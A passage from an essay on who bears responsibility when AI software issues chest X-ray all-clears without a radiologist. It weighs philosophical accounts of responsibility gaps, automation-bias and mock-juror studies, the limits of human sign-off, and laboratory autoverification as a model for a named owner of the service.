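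Nobody could have known that the software would give a low score to this particular X-ray, but radiologists can't predict which tumours they will overlook either. As in law, the software affects whether anyone is to blame mainly when the tumour was obvious, because a radiologist who missed it would probably have been careless, while the software's owners may have taken every reasonable precaution.

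Even then the gap covers only the misreading, and the smoker might still fairly blame the general practitioner for not ordering a CT scan.

### What would a payment leave open?

Blame is only one of the things that could be missing. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in four things: culpability (blame), moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher describes a further gap, which arises when people want to see a wrongdoer punished but no one deserves punishment. The table applies these ideas to the smoker.

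| Gap | What could be missing | Would compensation close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Someone whose wrong choice led to the miss | No |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can give the smoker the reasons for the all-clear | No |
| Public accountability | A public body that explains why it chose the software and how well it works | No, and a confidential settlement could hide the facts |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing misses is their job, and have the means and the will to do it | Partly, if the cost makes the hospital more careful |
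| Retribution | Someone who deserves punishment | No |

A payment closes the compensation gap, which Danaher considers the easiest to deal with. The law could make companies pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund could pay the patient. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such schemes may draw attention away from the other gaps. A company that can easily afford to compensate a few patients each year has little financial reason to prevent the harm, and a rule about who pays does not require anyone to explain the mistaken all-clear.

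The gap in active responsibility may matter most to future patients, because it exists before anything goes wrong. An engineer may believe safety is the hospital's concern, while the hospital believes the company dealt with it before selling the product. Staff may also know their duty but lack the training or confidence to carry it out. Nobody can bring a claim at that stage, because no patient has been harmed yet.

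Danaher bases the retribution gap on psychology. Experiments suggest that people want wrongdoers to be punished as much as they deserve, even when they say they favour deterrence. When a machine causes the harm, they will look for someone to punish and find nobody suitable. If dozens of engineers each contributed a little, each person's share of the blame would be far smaller than the harm. Danaher worries that people will settle on a scapegoat. In the smoker's case this would probably be the general practitioner, the only clinician the patient has met. The general practitioner could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system that somebody else controlled.

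But replacing radiologists may not widen this gap much. Danaher thinks retribution is fitting only for people who intended harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, and a radiologist who misses a tumour has usually made an ordinary mistake. Rajashakher Reddy, the Atlanta radiologist who signed reports on scans he had not opened, was an exception. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions whether the wish to punish deserves any moral weight in these cases. Danaher concedes that a strict believer in just deserts would see no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. His concern about scapegoats still applies, because people may act on the wish to punish whether or not it is justified.

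### Choosing a system that will miss some tumours

Several philosophers deny that there is a troubling gap. Somebody decided that the hospital would use the software, knowing it would miss some tumours. In 2019 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejected the assumption, in the argument about weapons, that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. Contaldo and colleagues take a similar view of radiologists, who they think must bear the burden of AI's mistakes because they deliberately brought it into their practice. That is fair to a radiologist who chose the software, but not to one whose hospital's managers bought it.

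Sparrow unintentionally gives the sceptics some support. He accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because the officer took that risk by firing. He would say the same of a weapon that was merely unpredictable. He sees a responsibility gap only when a machine chooses its own targets in some fuller sense. Software that gives an X-ray a score and compares it with a threshold does not choose in that sense, so the person who put it into service seems to be responsible for its errors, as the officer is for the shell.

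Matthias would not accept that a known error rate settles the matter. In a footnote he imagines someone pointing out that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He replies that this does not guarantee against errors, so it does not help to decide who is responsible for one. The hospital's manager is in a similar position, since the manager could not have known from the miss rate to call the smoker back.

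Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, take a position between these views. They argue that every engineered system has a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that morality requires of it, given how expensive it would be to make safer, how valuable it is and who bears the risk. Suppose a bridge collapses after the kind of heavy rain that comes only once in 300 years. If strengthening it against such rain would have taken money from better uses, nobody is to blame for the deaths. If one patient hallucinates after taking the malaria drug Mefloquine, we cannot tell whether the drug is reliable enough without knowing how many others did. Simpson and Müller hold that even when the drug is as safe as it ought to be, the company is responsible for the hallucinations, because it knowingly sells a product that can cause them, and it may owe compensation. But it is not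 to blame, because it has done nothing wrong.

All-clears are more like the drug than the bridge. Suppose a hospital decides, on good grounds, to accept one serious miss in every 650 all-clears. That is about the rate of clinically significant disagreements in the Birmingham study of ChestLink. Missing the smoker's tumour does not by itself show whether the software met that standard. If the software did meet it, the hospital would be responsible for the miss and might owe the smoker something, but nobody would be to blame.

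Now suppose the rate had risen to one in 200 because nobody was checking. Of every 13 patients with a serious miss, four would have had one even with the checks. Somebody would clearly be to blame for neglecting the checks, but the smoker might never learn whether that neglect made a difference to their own X-ray. Rerunning the software might settle this if the cause was a changed threshold, but probably wouldn't if it was something less definite, such as a gradual change in the hospital's patients.

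A good average is also not enough. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would halve everyone's risk, reducing expected deaths to 20. Another would almost remove the risk for 19 million people but make it five times as high for the other million, reducing expected deaths to 11. The second policy saves more lives, but the million could fairly object that other people's safety does not justify putting them in greater danger.

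The smoker could make the same objection. Software might miss fewer tumours than radiologists overall and still leave people with worrying symptoms worse off, because a radiologist could have acted on symptoms such as the smoker's weight loss. A manager who knew this and let the software clear such patients anyway could be blamed, even if the software did better on average. The manager would have a much better defence if the software cleared only people without symptoms, or if the smoker's X-ray would otherwise have gone unread for months. Simpson and Müller compare a new risk with the one people would have faced without the technology, and for some patients the alternative to the software is a long wait or no reading.

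Their proposal leaves open who should set the tolerance level. It requires the risk to be lower than it would be with people doing the job, and as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this invites engineers to decide what counts as safe enough, and that they may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect even if the public would disagree. The objection applies to hospitals too. Radiologists and managers can estimate how many tumours a threshold will miss, but they have no special authority to decide how many missed tumours a shorter queue is worth.

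People who accept a miss rate are responsible for that decision and for its overall results. But they are to blame for the smoker's missed tumour only if the decision was careless or unfair to patients like the smoker.

### Would a gap be harmful?

Even if everyone involved had chosen well, there might still be a small responsibility gap. The philosopher Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who worry about such gaps have not made clear why the gaps are so bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had given some answers: people who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and people who have been wronged may have nobody to resent. Inspections and insurance could deal with much of the first two problems. They would not help with the third, but it is hard to say that the smoker is entitled to resent someone if nobody has done anything wrong.

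Danaher has since argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a gap. Some choices are painful because every option sacrifices something important, and leaving them to a machine could spare people the burden. This does not describe scan reporting very well, because reading an X-ray mostly means seeing what is there. The painful choice is how many missed tumours to accept in return for faster results, and people still make that choice when they set the threshold.

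### Can someone take responsibility?

Other philosophers think we should ask somebody to take responsibility instead of searching for a person who is already responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they call a "blank check". A hospital's medical director could accept responsibility in the same way for every all-clear.

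Blame probably cannot work like this. If the director had chosen and monitored the software well, promising to accept the blame would not turn a faultless decision into a bad one. The smoker would have somebody to be angry with, but the anger would be no more deserved than before. Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher in Hamburg, rejected the blank check in favor of a less demanding version. He argued in 2022 that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI by saying so, before or after it occurs, much as a promise creates an obligation. The director would then owe the smoker an explanation and a response, without pretending to be guilty.

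This is more plausible, but it depends on somebody volunteering. The people with the most to explain may keep quiet, and a company could put forward a spokesperson who knows nothing about the software and cannot change it. Saying "I take responsibility" does little for the smoker unless the speaker can find out what happened and do something about it.

Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that people who build computer systems are morally entangled with them and ought to take responsibility for the harm the systems do, even when the builders are not at fault. This offers an answer to the problem of volunteers. In an older example from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel worse about it than any bystander, and we would think badly of him if he didn't. Similarly, parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window should offer to repair it, even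 if they did nothing wrong.

It is harder to say who is entangled with the smoker's tumour. An engineer in another country may have worked on one small part of the program, while the general practitioner told the smoker in person that the X-ray was clear. Entanglement seems to come in degrees, and it may be strongest for someone who had little influence over the software. Goetze separates accepting fault from taking on obligations. The doctor could take on an obligation to get the smoker an explanation without accepting fault for the reading, and the company could take on an obligation to find out why its software gave the tumour a low score.

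Much of this work can start before anyone is harmed. In *Responsibility beyond design* (2022), Martin Sand and colleagues say that doctors who use AI have forward-looking duties to know what range of results is reasonable, notice if their own skills are fading, and watch for a decline in the system's accuracy. With autonomous reporting, no doctor uses the software on the smoker's X-ray, so a hospital would have to give these duties to someone else or they would lapse. Mudgal and Das (2019), in *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology*, add a duty to investigate the cause of every error and report the findings to the company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose more generally that, for each thing a system does, at least one person should both understand the system's abilities and limits and know that others may rightly hold them responsible for that action.

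### Who can explain, and who can apologise?

The smoker might ask why the software missed the tumour, why the hospital let software clear someone with these symptoms, and why nobody ordered a CT scan. The company may be able to answer the first question in part, by testing similar images. The manager who approved the software can answer the second, and the general practitioner can answer the third. None of these answers depends on a person having judged the X-ray.

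A radiologist could explain a missed tumour better than the software only in some cases. If the radiologist saw a shadow and took it for a rib, the patient could hear that reasoning and dispute it. But radiologists miss many tumours because they never notice them, and then they have no reasoning to give. "I looked at your X-ray and I didn't see it" is honest, but it explains little more than the software's low score does.

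A radiologist who misses a tumour can say "I missed it, and I'm sorry", which admits a mistake and accepts it as their own. Nobody at the hospital can say that about a tumour the software missed. A manager who carelessly decided to use the software can apologise fully for that decision, because it was their own. The Portsmouth trust could likewise apologise to Mr J for its own policy, even if the person who wrote the letter had never seen his X-ray.

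If the hospital did nothing wrong, the most it can honestly say is that it chose the software knowing some tumours would be missed, that the software missed the smoker's, and that the hospital deeply regrets this. Some patients would find that cold. The statement would mean more if someone who chose the software made it to the smoker in person than if it came in a letter from the complaints department. It would mean still more if the hospital had by then looked for other patients with the same kind of missed tumour.

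Because these duties fall on different people, the general practitioner may assume that the hospital will explain, while the hospital waits for the company to finish its tests. Someone therefore has to make sure that the smoker gets all three answers. The hospital is the obvious choice, because it selected the software and can ask both the company and the doctor for information.

### Which disagreements would change practice?

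Much of this debate is about what to call things. Matthias would say that nobody is responsible for the smoker's missed tumour, while Simpson and Müller would say that the company is responsible but not to blame. Kiener (2025) now thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. All of them could accept that several people knew the software would miss some tumours, and that none of them knew it would miss this one. *Responsibility gaps and technology* connects the dispute to an older one about how much feelings such as resentment should count when we decide who is responsible, but a hospital can run its service before that is settled.

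The hospital needs to know whether a low average miss rate can justify a higher risk for some patients. If it can, the hospital may let the software clear anyone's X-ray. Otherwise, a person should report the X-rays of patients with symptoms like the smoker's, unless that would leave those patients worse off.

A second practical disagreement is about whether a hospital may use such software if nobody would be to blame for its errors. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, notes that many people think medical practice is acceptable only if responsibility can be located. If they mean that someone must be to blame for each error, autonomous reporting would be wrong however accurate it became, and a tuberculosis programme with no radiologists might have to leave X-rays unread. That seems worse than having nobody to blame. If they mean that somebody must be answerable for the service,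 the condition is reasonable and a hospital can meet it. This condition matters most in poor areas, since Goisauf and Cano Abadía (2022), in *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, cite a warning that the risks may be greater where no local radiologist can overrule the software.

If people become answerable only by agreeing to be, a hospital should get a named person's agreement before the software clears its first X-ray. But if Goetze is right about entanglement, the company's engineers owe the smoker a response even if they never agreed to give one.

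## Does a human signature close the gap?

Having a radiologist sign each all-clear is the usual way to make a named person answer for it. UK radiation law and the reimbursement rules in Vilnius already require a signature. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Geis, Brady and colleagues, 2019) summarises the position of seven European and North American societies, which hold that radiologists "will remain ultimately responsible for patient care". Software companies rely on the signature too. In November 2026 a2z Radiology AI announced EU certification for a tool that detects 182 findings on CT scans and supplies material for a draft report. The company expects the physician to review the whole scan independently and to remain responsible for the diagnosis.

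Suppose the smoker's hospital keeps its software but requires a radiologist to sign each report. The all-clear appears on the radiologist's screen as a finished report, the radiologist signs it, and the general practitioner receives a document with the radiologist's name and registration number. The report expresses the radiologist's own judgement only if they had time to look at the X-ray, read it independently of the software, and were free to disagree with the result.

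### Time to look

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a system in China that takes about three seconds to receive a chest X-ray, write a draft report and put the text into the radiologist's reporting program. The radiologist can then edit the draft, and a senior physician signs the final version.

Most of the evidence on how much time this saves comes from developers. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported spending an average of 26 minutes interpreting and reporting a CT scan without the software and 13 minutes with it. The developers ran this study themselves and left accuracy and safety for separate evaluation. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, gives a preliminary time saving of 18% for another company's chest X-ray software. That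 is close to the 15.5% at Northwestern, where the drafts did not reduce accuracy, according to Morton in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*.

Parikh and Lexa (2026) are more doubtful in *Radiologist burnout*. They cite a review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. More than half of the studies had actual or possible conflicts of interest, and the reviewers found no significant effect when they pooled the results of 12 studies.

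Even a real time saving may come from radiologists spending less time on the images. A CT scan with several abnormalities takes a while to describe, so software can save typing without shortening the time a radiologist spends looking. But a normal chest X-ray report is only a few lines long, so if signing a machine's all-clear is much quicker than reporting the X-ray from scratch, the radiologist is probably looking at the image for less time. In PRAIM, the German screening study, radiologists spent about half as long on mammograms marked normal as on unmarked ones. Part of that difference is sensible, because the marked mammograms were easier, but the study cannot show how much.

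The radiologist would also be looking for something very rare. In Birmingham, about 1 in 650 of ChestLink's all-clears had a clinically significant discrepancy. A radiologist who signed 40 all-clears a day would see one about every 16 working days. On the other days, the radiologist would sign the same reports whether they read the scans carefully or only glanced at them. Knowable Magazine uses the term "automation complacency" for the loss of vigilance that can follow long experience with a reliable system. Geis and colleagues warn that reading quickly makes people more likely to overlook a machine's failures.

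Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had used AI. Fifteen wanted to keep human oversight, but seven feared that colleagues would come to depend on accurate software, particularly when screening normal scans or working under time pressure. One thought instead that trying to catch the software's mistakes would make them more alert. Chupetlovska and colleagues point out that heavy workloads make AI attractive and superficial checking more likely.

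### Does the radiologist read independently?

A radiologist who sees the software's result first may repeat it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested this on X-rays much like the smoker's in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer, and the researchers told the radiologists that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75. The first session had no AI. In the others, the radiologists saw a label of "normal" or "abnormal" that they believed came from a real program. One of the researchers had chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong, including "normal" labels on four X-rays of patients with cancer.

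Without AI, the radiologists missed these four cancers 2.7% of the time. With the wrong label, they missed them between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented it. Some radiologists gave an all-clear to patients they would otherwise have sent for a CT scan, because they thought the AI had cleared those patients. The analysis covers five radiologists, because the sixth partly saw through the cover story, so each figure comes from about 20 readings. The exact rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

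Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammography experiment with a similar result. When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers using it recognised the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers working without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a better-known experiment from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Correct suggestions probably helped the readers, so these gaps overstate how much the wrong ones lowered their accuracy. An error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher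 than a hospital should tolerate, although readers who noticed so many mistakes had good reason to become sceptical.

Experience gave more protection in a later experiment with brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. An aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened artery. When software marked aneurysms that did not exist, the share of these scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. But knowing that a system is unreliable may not be enough to protect readers from its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians, including experts, knew this and still followed a system's wrong advice about chest X-rays.

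Other evidence shows radiologists overruling software quite readily. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave the second opinion on mammograms that either AI or another person had read first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if AI had given that opinion. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the software raised more false alarms. Many of the AI errors that radiologists corrected were therefore probably false alarms.

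*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes LungIMPACT, a large randomised trial of software that prioritised chest X-rays. Reporters rapidly dismissed most of the software's false alarms. Some patients whose warnings they dismissed later turned out to have cancer, though the researchers knew of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made an error.

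A false alarm is easier to correct than a wrong all-clear, which is always an error of omission. A warning about a nodule gives the radiologist a particular place to check, but an all-clear leaves the whole image to search. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from medical consultations, similarly reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions were particularly hard to spot because the clinician had to notice something that was not there.

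Radiologists catch some of these omissions. In PRAIM, those using the software found 20 cancers on mammograms it had marked as normal. Nobody knows how many they missed, but even a brief look before signing can help a patient.

### AI-drafted reports in 2026

By the end of November 2026, the FDA had granted "breakthrough" status to at least three tools that draft radiology reports. This status speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit a company to sell the product. Cognita received it first, in March. Aidoc received it in June for First Read, and named automation bias as a known risk of generative AI in reporting in its announcement (Aidoc, 2026). Harrison.ai received it most recently (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

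Aidoc has since released a preliminary study of its own product, First Read, described in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialists reviewed more than 20,000 reports on CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which radiologists had used First Read. They found discrepancies in 2.4% of the CT reports written with it and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

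This could be consistent with the experiments. Software that is nearly always correct can improve the average report even if radiologists rarely notice its mistakes, and Bernstein's radiologists were also more accurate when the label was right. Patients as a group would then benefit from the drafts, but a patient whose draft wrongly gave the all-clear would gain little from the radiologist's signature. Measuring how much the signature adds would require Aidoc to report how often radiologists corrected drafts that had missed something.

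Unedited AI drafts are close to human reports in quality. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. A radiologist who signs without reading the scan therefore passes on a report almost as good as their own. But people and software tend to make different mistakes, and human sign-off makes use of that difference only if the radiologist reads the scan.

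A study at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, gives an idea of how large the benefit can be. Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that Aidoc's software analysed 3,856 brain scans while radiologists reported them as usual, without seeing its results. The software found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had missed, and the radiologists found 30 that the software had missed. If the radiologists had simply signed the software's results, they would have missed those 30. Specialists reviewed only the scans on which the results differed, so the study does not count aneurysms that both missed.

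The Northwell radiologists read independently because the researchers hid the software's output. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns against assuming the same benefit when people see that output. It notes that recent studies question whether a radiologist and an AI tool will catch each other's errors.

### Freedom to disagree

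Bernstein's group also tested whether people find it harder to disagree with software when the disagreement stays on record. In one session, they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would not be saved. The X-rays and labels were the same in both sessions.

When a scan was wrongly labelled "abnormal", the radiologists recommended an unnecessary CT scan 86.0% of the time if the label would stay on file and 80.5% of the time if it would not. Without AI, they had done so 51.4% of the time. When cancers were wrongly labelled "normal", they missed 33.0% if the label would stay on file and 26.7% if it would not, but this difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives some support for deleting "abnormal" labels, but much less for deleting "normal" ones. The radiologists knew that nobody could sue them over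 their answers, so the effect might be larger in a real hospital.

The record is likely to matter more for warnings than for all-clears, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning leaves evidence that a lawyer can use if the patient has cancer. Overruling an all-clear when the patient is healthy usually leads to an unnecessary CT scan, which seldom results in a claim. Workload is more likely than legal risk to discourage radiologists from overruling an all-clear, since they have to write a new report and may have to defend the extra scan.

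Parikh and Lexa report that some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on the images, and that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with a false alarm. This takes time and can cause resentment. Watts, who once wrote rules for storing images at 19 hospitals, chose to let radiologists see the software's marks on mammograms and then delete them. Watts later founded an AI company and overstates Bernstein's results.

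If the software's output is deleted, the patient loses the best evidence for a claim that the software gave the smoker's tumour a low score, or that the radiologist merely accepted its result. The hospital should keep the record unless there is better proof that deletion helps radiologists to resist a wrong all-clear.

Marking suspicious areas on the X-rays may also reduce misses. In one session of the experiment, the software appeared to draw a box around each suspicious area it had found, and misses on the four wrongly labelled cancers fell to 20.7%, even though those X-rays had no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on other X-rays and left more attention for the ones marked normal. But this session always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

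### Who takes the blame?

If a radiologist signs the report, the smoker has a person to blame, but the radiologist could become a "moral crumple zone", and so could the general practitioner. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses this term for a person who has little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations responsible for it. She named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

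One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They received much of the blame, although years of relying on automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

A signing radiologist fits this description only in part, because they can open the X-ray, disagree with the software or refuse to sign. How well it fits depends on the hospital. If managers expect one radiologist to sign hundreds of all-clears in a shift, the radiologist loses most of that control but still takes the blame.

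Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how people would assign blame. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes one published in *NEJM AI*. In it, 652 US adults judged an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 judged one over a missed chest abnormality that led to delayed treatment and the patient's death. Researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions. In one, the radiologist had no AI. In the others, AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some people also learned how often the AI was wrong.

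In the brain bleed case, the radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but people judged it more harshly when an AI had found the bleed. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient in that version, compared with just over 56% when there was no AI and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed.

The version in which both missed the bleed is closest to the smoker's case. Half of the participants still found against the radiologist, so the machine's error gave little protection. But when people also learned what share of the AI's negative results were wrong, only a third found against the radiologist. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they know it doesn't. Participants decided only whether the radiologist was liable, so the result does not show whether they would have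 shifted the blame to the hospital or the software company.

In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. These figures come from *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a summary by Penn State, which took part in the study.

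The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the mock jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for reading the scan independently. But AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment does not show whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI missed the abnormality. The mock jurors were also American, whereas in England judges decide negligence claims without a jury.

These results give radiologists a reason to follow AI even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, who worked on the experiment, told Penn State that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". He thinks patients then face unnecessary tests and worry. When the AI gives an all-clear, following it could instead leave a patient without a test they need.

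### Would radiologists accept responsibility?

Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists. Nine said they would take full responsibility for an error involving AI, four were unsure, and four thought responsibility should lie with developers or producers, particularly if the AI worked without supervision. Parikh and Lexa cite a larger survey of European radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

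Kiener argues that people can become answerable by agreeing to be. If so, the nine interviewees who would accept full responsibility might provide the answerable person that autonomous reporting lacks. But agreeing would not give them any reasons to offer for an all-clear they had only glanced at. The interviewees may also have imagined a report they had time to check.

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, objects more generally to relying on human oversight. In 2022 he examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that requiring it can make matters worse. In his view, the requirement makes a poor system seem safe enough to adopt, and when the system fails, the organisations that built and chose it can blame the person who was supposed to be checking.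 Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

Requiring a radiologist's signature on an all-clear could let software report scans alone in practice without meeting the standard for doing so. Suppose the software is not accurate enough for a regulator to certify it for autonomous reporting. The company could sell it as decision support instead, on the understanding that a radiologist will catch its mistakes. A hospital that was short of radiologists could then give them so many all-clears to sign that they had no time to catch any.

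Green's argument shows that the hospital should not count the signature as a safeguard until it has measured how many wrong all-clears its radiologists stop. This does not mean such software is harmful, since drafts may still improve reports on average.

### What a signature still gives the patient

Even so, a signed report names someone who can be questioned. If the smoker kept losing weight, the general practitioner could ring the radiologist who signed the report and ask them to look at the X-ray again. If the report was wrong, the radiologist would have a professional duty to correct it and be open about the mistake. A regulator could ask how they came to sign it, much as prosecutors did with the Atlanta radiologist who signed reports on scans he had not opened. A radiologist can also object to signing too many all-clears in a shift, which gives patients some protection before anything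 goes wrong.

A signature would mean more if the radiologist read the X-ray before seeing the software's result. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and his co-authors think this order should in theory reduce automation bias and prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. But seeing the result later can still make a radiologist too sure of a wrong answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees rated mammograms and then saw the AI's assessment. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was greater trust in the AI, which may have reassured them without making them look again.

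The drawback is that a radiologist who reads every X-ray before seeing the software's result does all the work of ordinary reporting and then has a second result to consider. This may catch more tumours, but it will not shorten the queue.

Hospitals that cannot afford this could at least check whether radiologists are reading what they sign. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, whose Cognita unit makes drafting software, suggests monitoring how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. She told Knowable Magazine that if a radiologist accepts 99 of 100 results from software that is only 95% accurate, somebody should talk to them. In Birmingham, clinicians had reported an abnormality on about 4% of the X-rays that ChestLink cleared, so a radiologist who signed several hundred all-clears without changing one would stand out. But most of those abnormalities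 were not clinically significant, so a normal rate of disagreement would not prove that the radiologist could catch the rare serious miss.

The table compares three ways of signing an all-clear against the six functions of a reporter.

| Function | Signs without opening the X-ray | Looks after seeing the software's result | Reads first, then sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the image | No | Partly, and under the software's influence | Yes |
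| Relating it to the clinical question | Only if they read the request | If they have time | Yes |
| Adopting the judgement by name | In name only | Depends on how carefully they look | Yes |
| Being reachable for questions | Yes, but they must read the X-ray before they can answer | Yes | Yes |
| Correcting and disclosing errors | Yes, once somebody reports a problem | Yes | Yes |
| Being open to discipline and suit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

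A radiologist who signs without looking at the X-ray can therefore still help the smoker after the cancer is found, but does almost nothing to find it sooner unless they read the clinical question in the request. That takes only a few seconds, and if the request mentions smoking, a cough and weight loss, the radiologist could recommend a CT scan without checking the software's reading. For this patient, reading the request would probably be a better use of those seconds than glancing at the X-ray, as long as the report made clear that no person had read the image.

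## What could take the place of the missing person?

A hospital could issue routine all-clears without a radiologist and cover the radiologist's functions in other ways. Software would read the image, but somebody would still have to relate the result to the clinical question, vouch for it, answer questions, correct errors and face the consequences of a mistake. Clinical laboratories have already dealt with much of this problem, because many release routine blood results that nobody has looked at.

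### A named owner of the service

Laboratories call the practice autoverification. A computer checks each result against a set of rules and releases the results that pass every rule. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes a system that uses 25,487 rules and issues about 80,000 reports a day on its own.

*National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) explains how Croatian laboratories should write such rules. The computer holds back a result if the patient's age or sex is missing, the analyser reported a fault, or the value falls outside a range the laboratory has chosen. It also holds back any value that needs urgent attention, so that a person can confirm it and contact the clinician.

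A "delta check" compares a patient's new result with their previous one. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, typically varies by about 4% within one person and 16% between people, so a sudden jump may mean somebody has mixed up two patients' samples. Potassium is less useful for this because it varies almost as much within one person as between people. The laboratory manager approves all the rules, and staff need a way to stop a system that releases results in real time.

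One person answers for the whole process of blood testing, even though no one adopts each result as their own judgement. eCFR's *Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* sets out the American rules for laboratories that perform complex tests. The director may delegate tasks but remains responsible for making sure people do them properly. The director must ensure that the methods are good enough for patient care and that the laboratory reports results only while its systems are working. The laboratory must also pass proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends it samples to analyse. Finally, the director must make sure someone can advise clinicians on what a result means for a particular patient.

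A hospital could appoint a radiologist as director of autonomous reporting with the same duties. The smoker's general practitioner would then have someone to ring about the all-clear. The director could not say why the software gave this X-ray a low score, but could look at the image, explain what the software tends to miss and correct the report.

The comparison with a blood test has limits. A potassium level is a measurement that the doctor who receives it must interpret, whereas "nothing found" is already an interpretation of the whole image. The laboratory's rules catch results that look implausible, but such rules would not catch a missed tumour, because a wrong all-clear looks the same as a correct one.

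Laboratories also test their analysers with control samples whose contents they know. A hospital could do something similar by running the software every morning on old X-rays from patients whose outcomes it knows. This would expose a changed threshold or a faulty update, but it would not show that a new X-ray machine was producing images the software couldn't handle, because the old images came from other machines.

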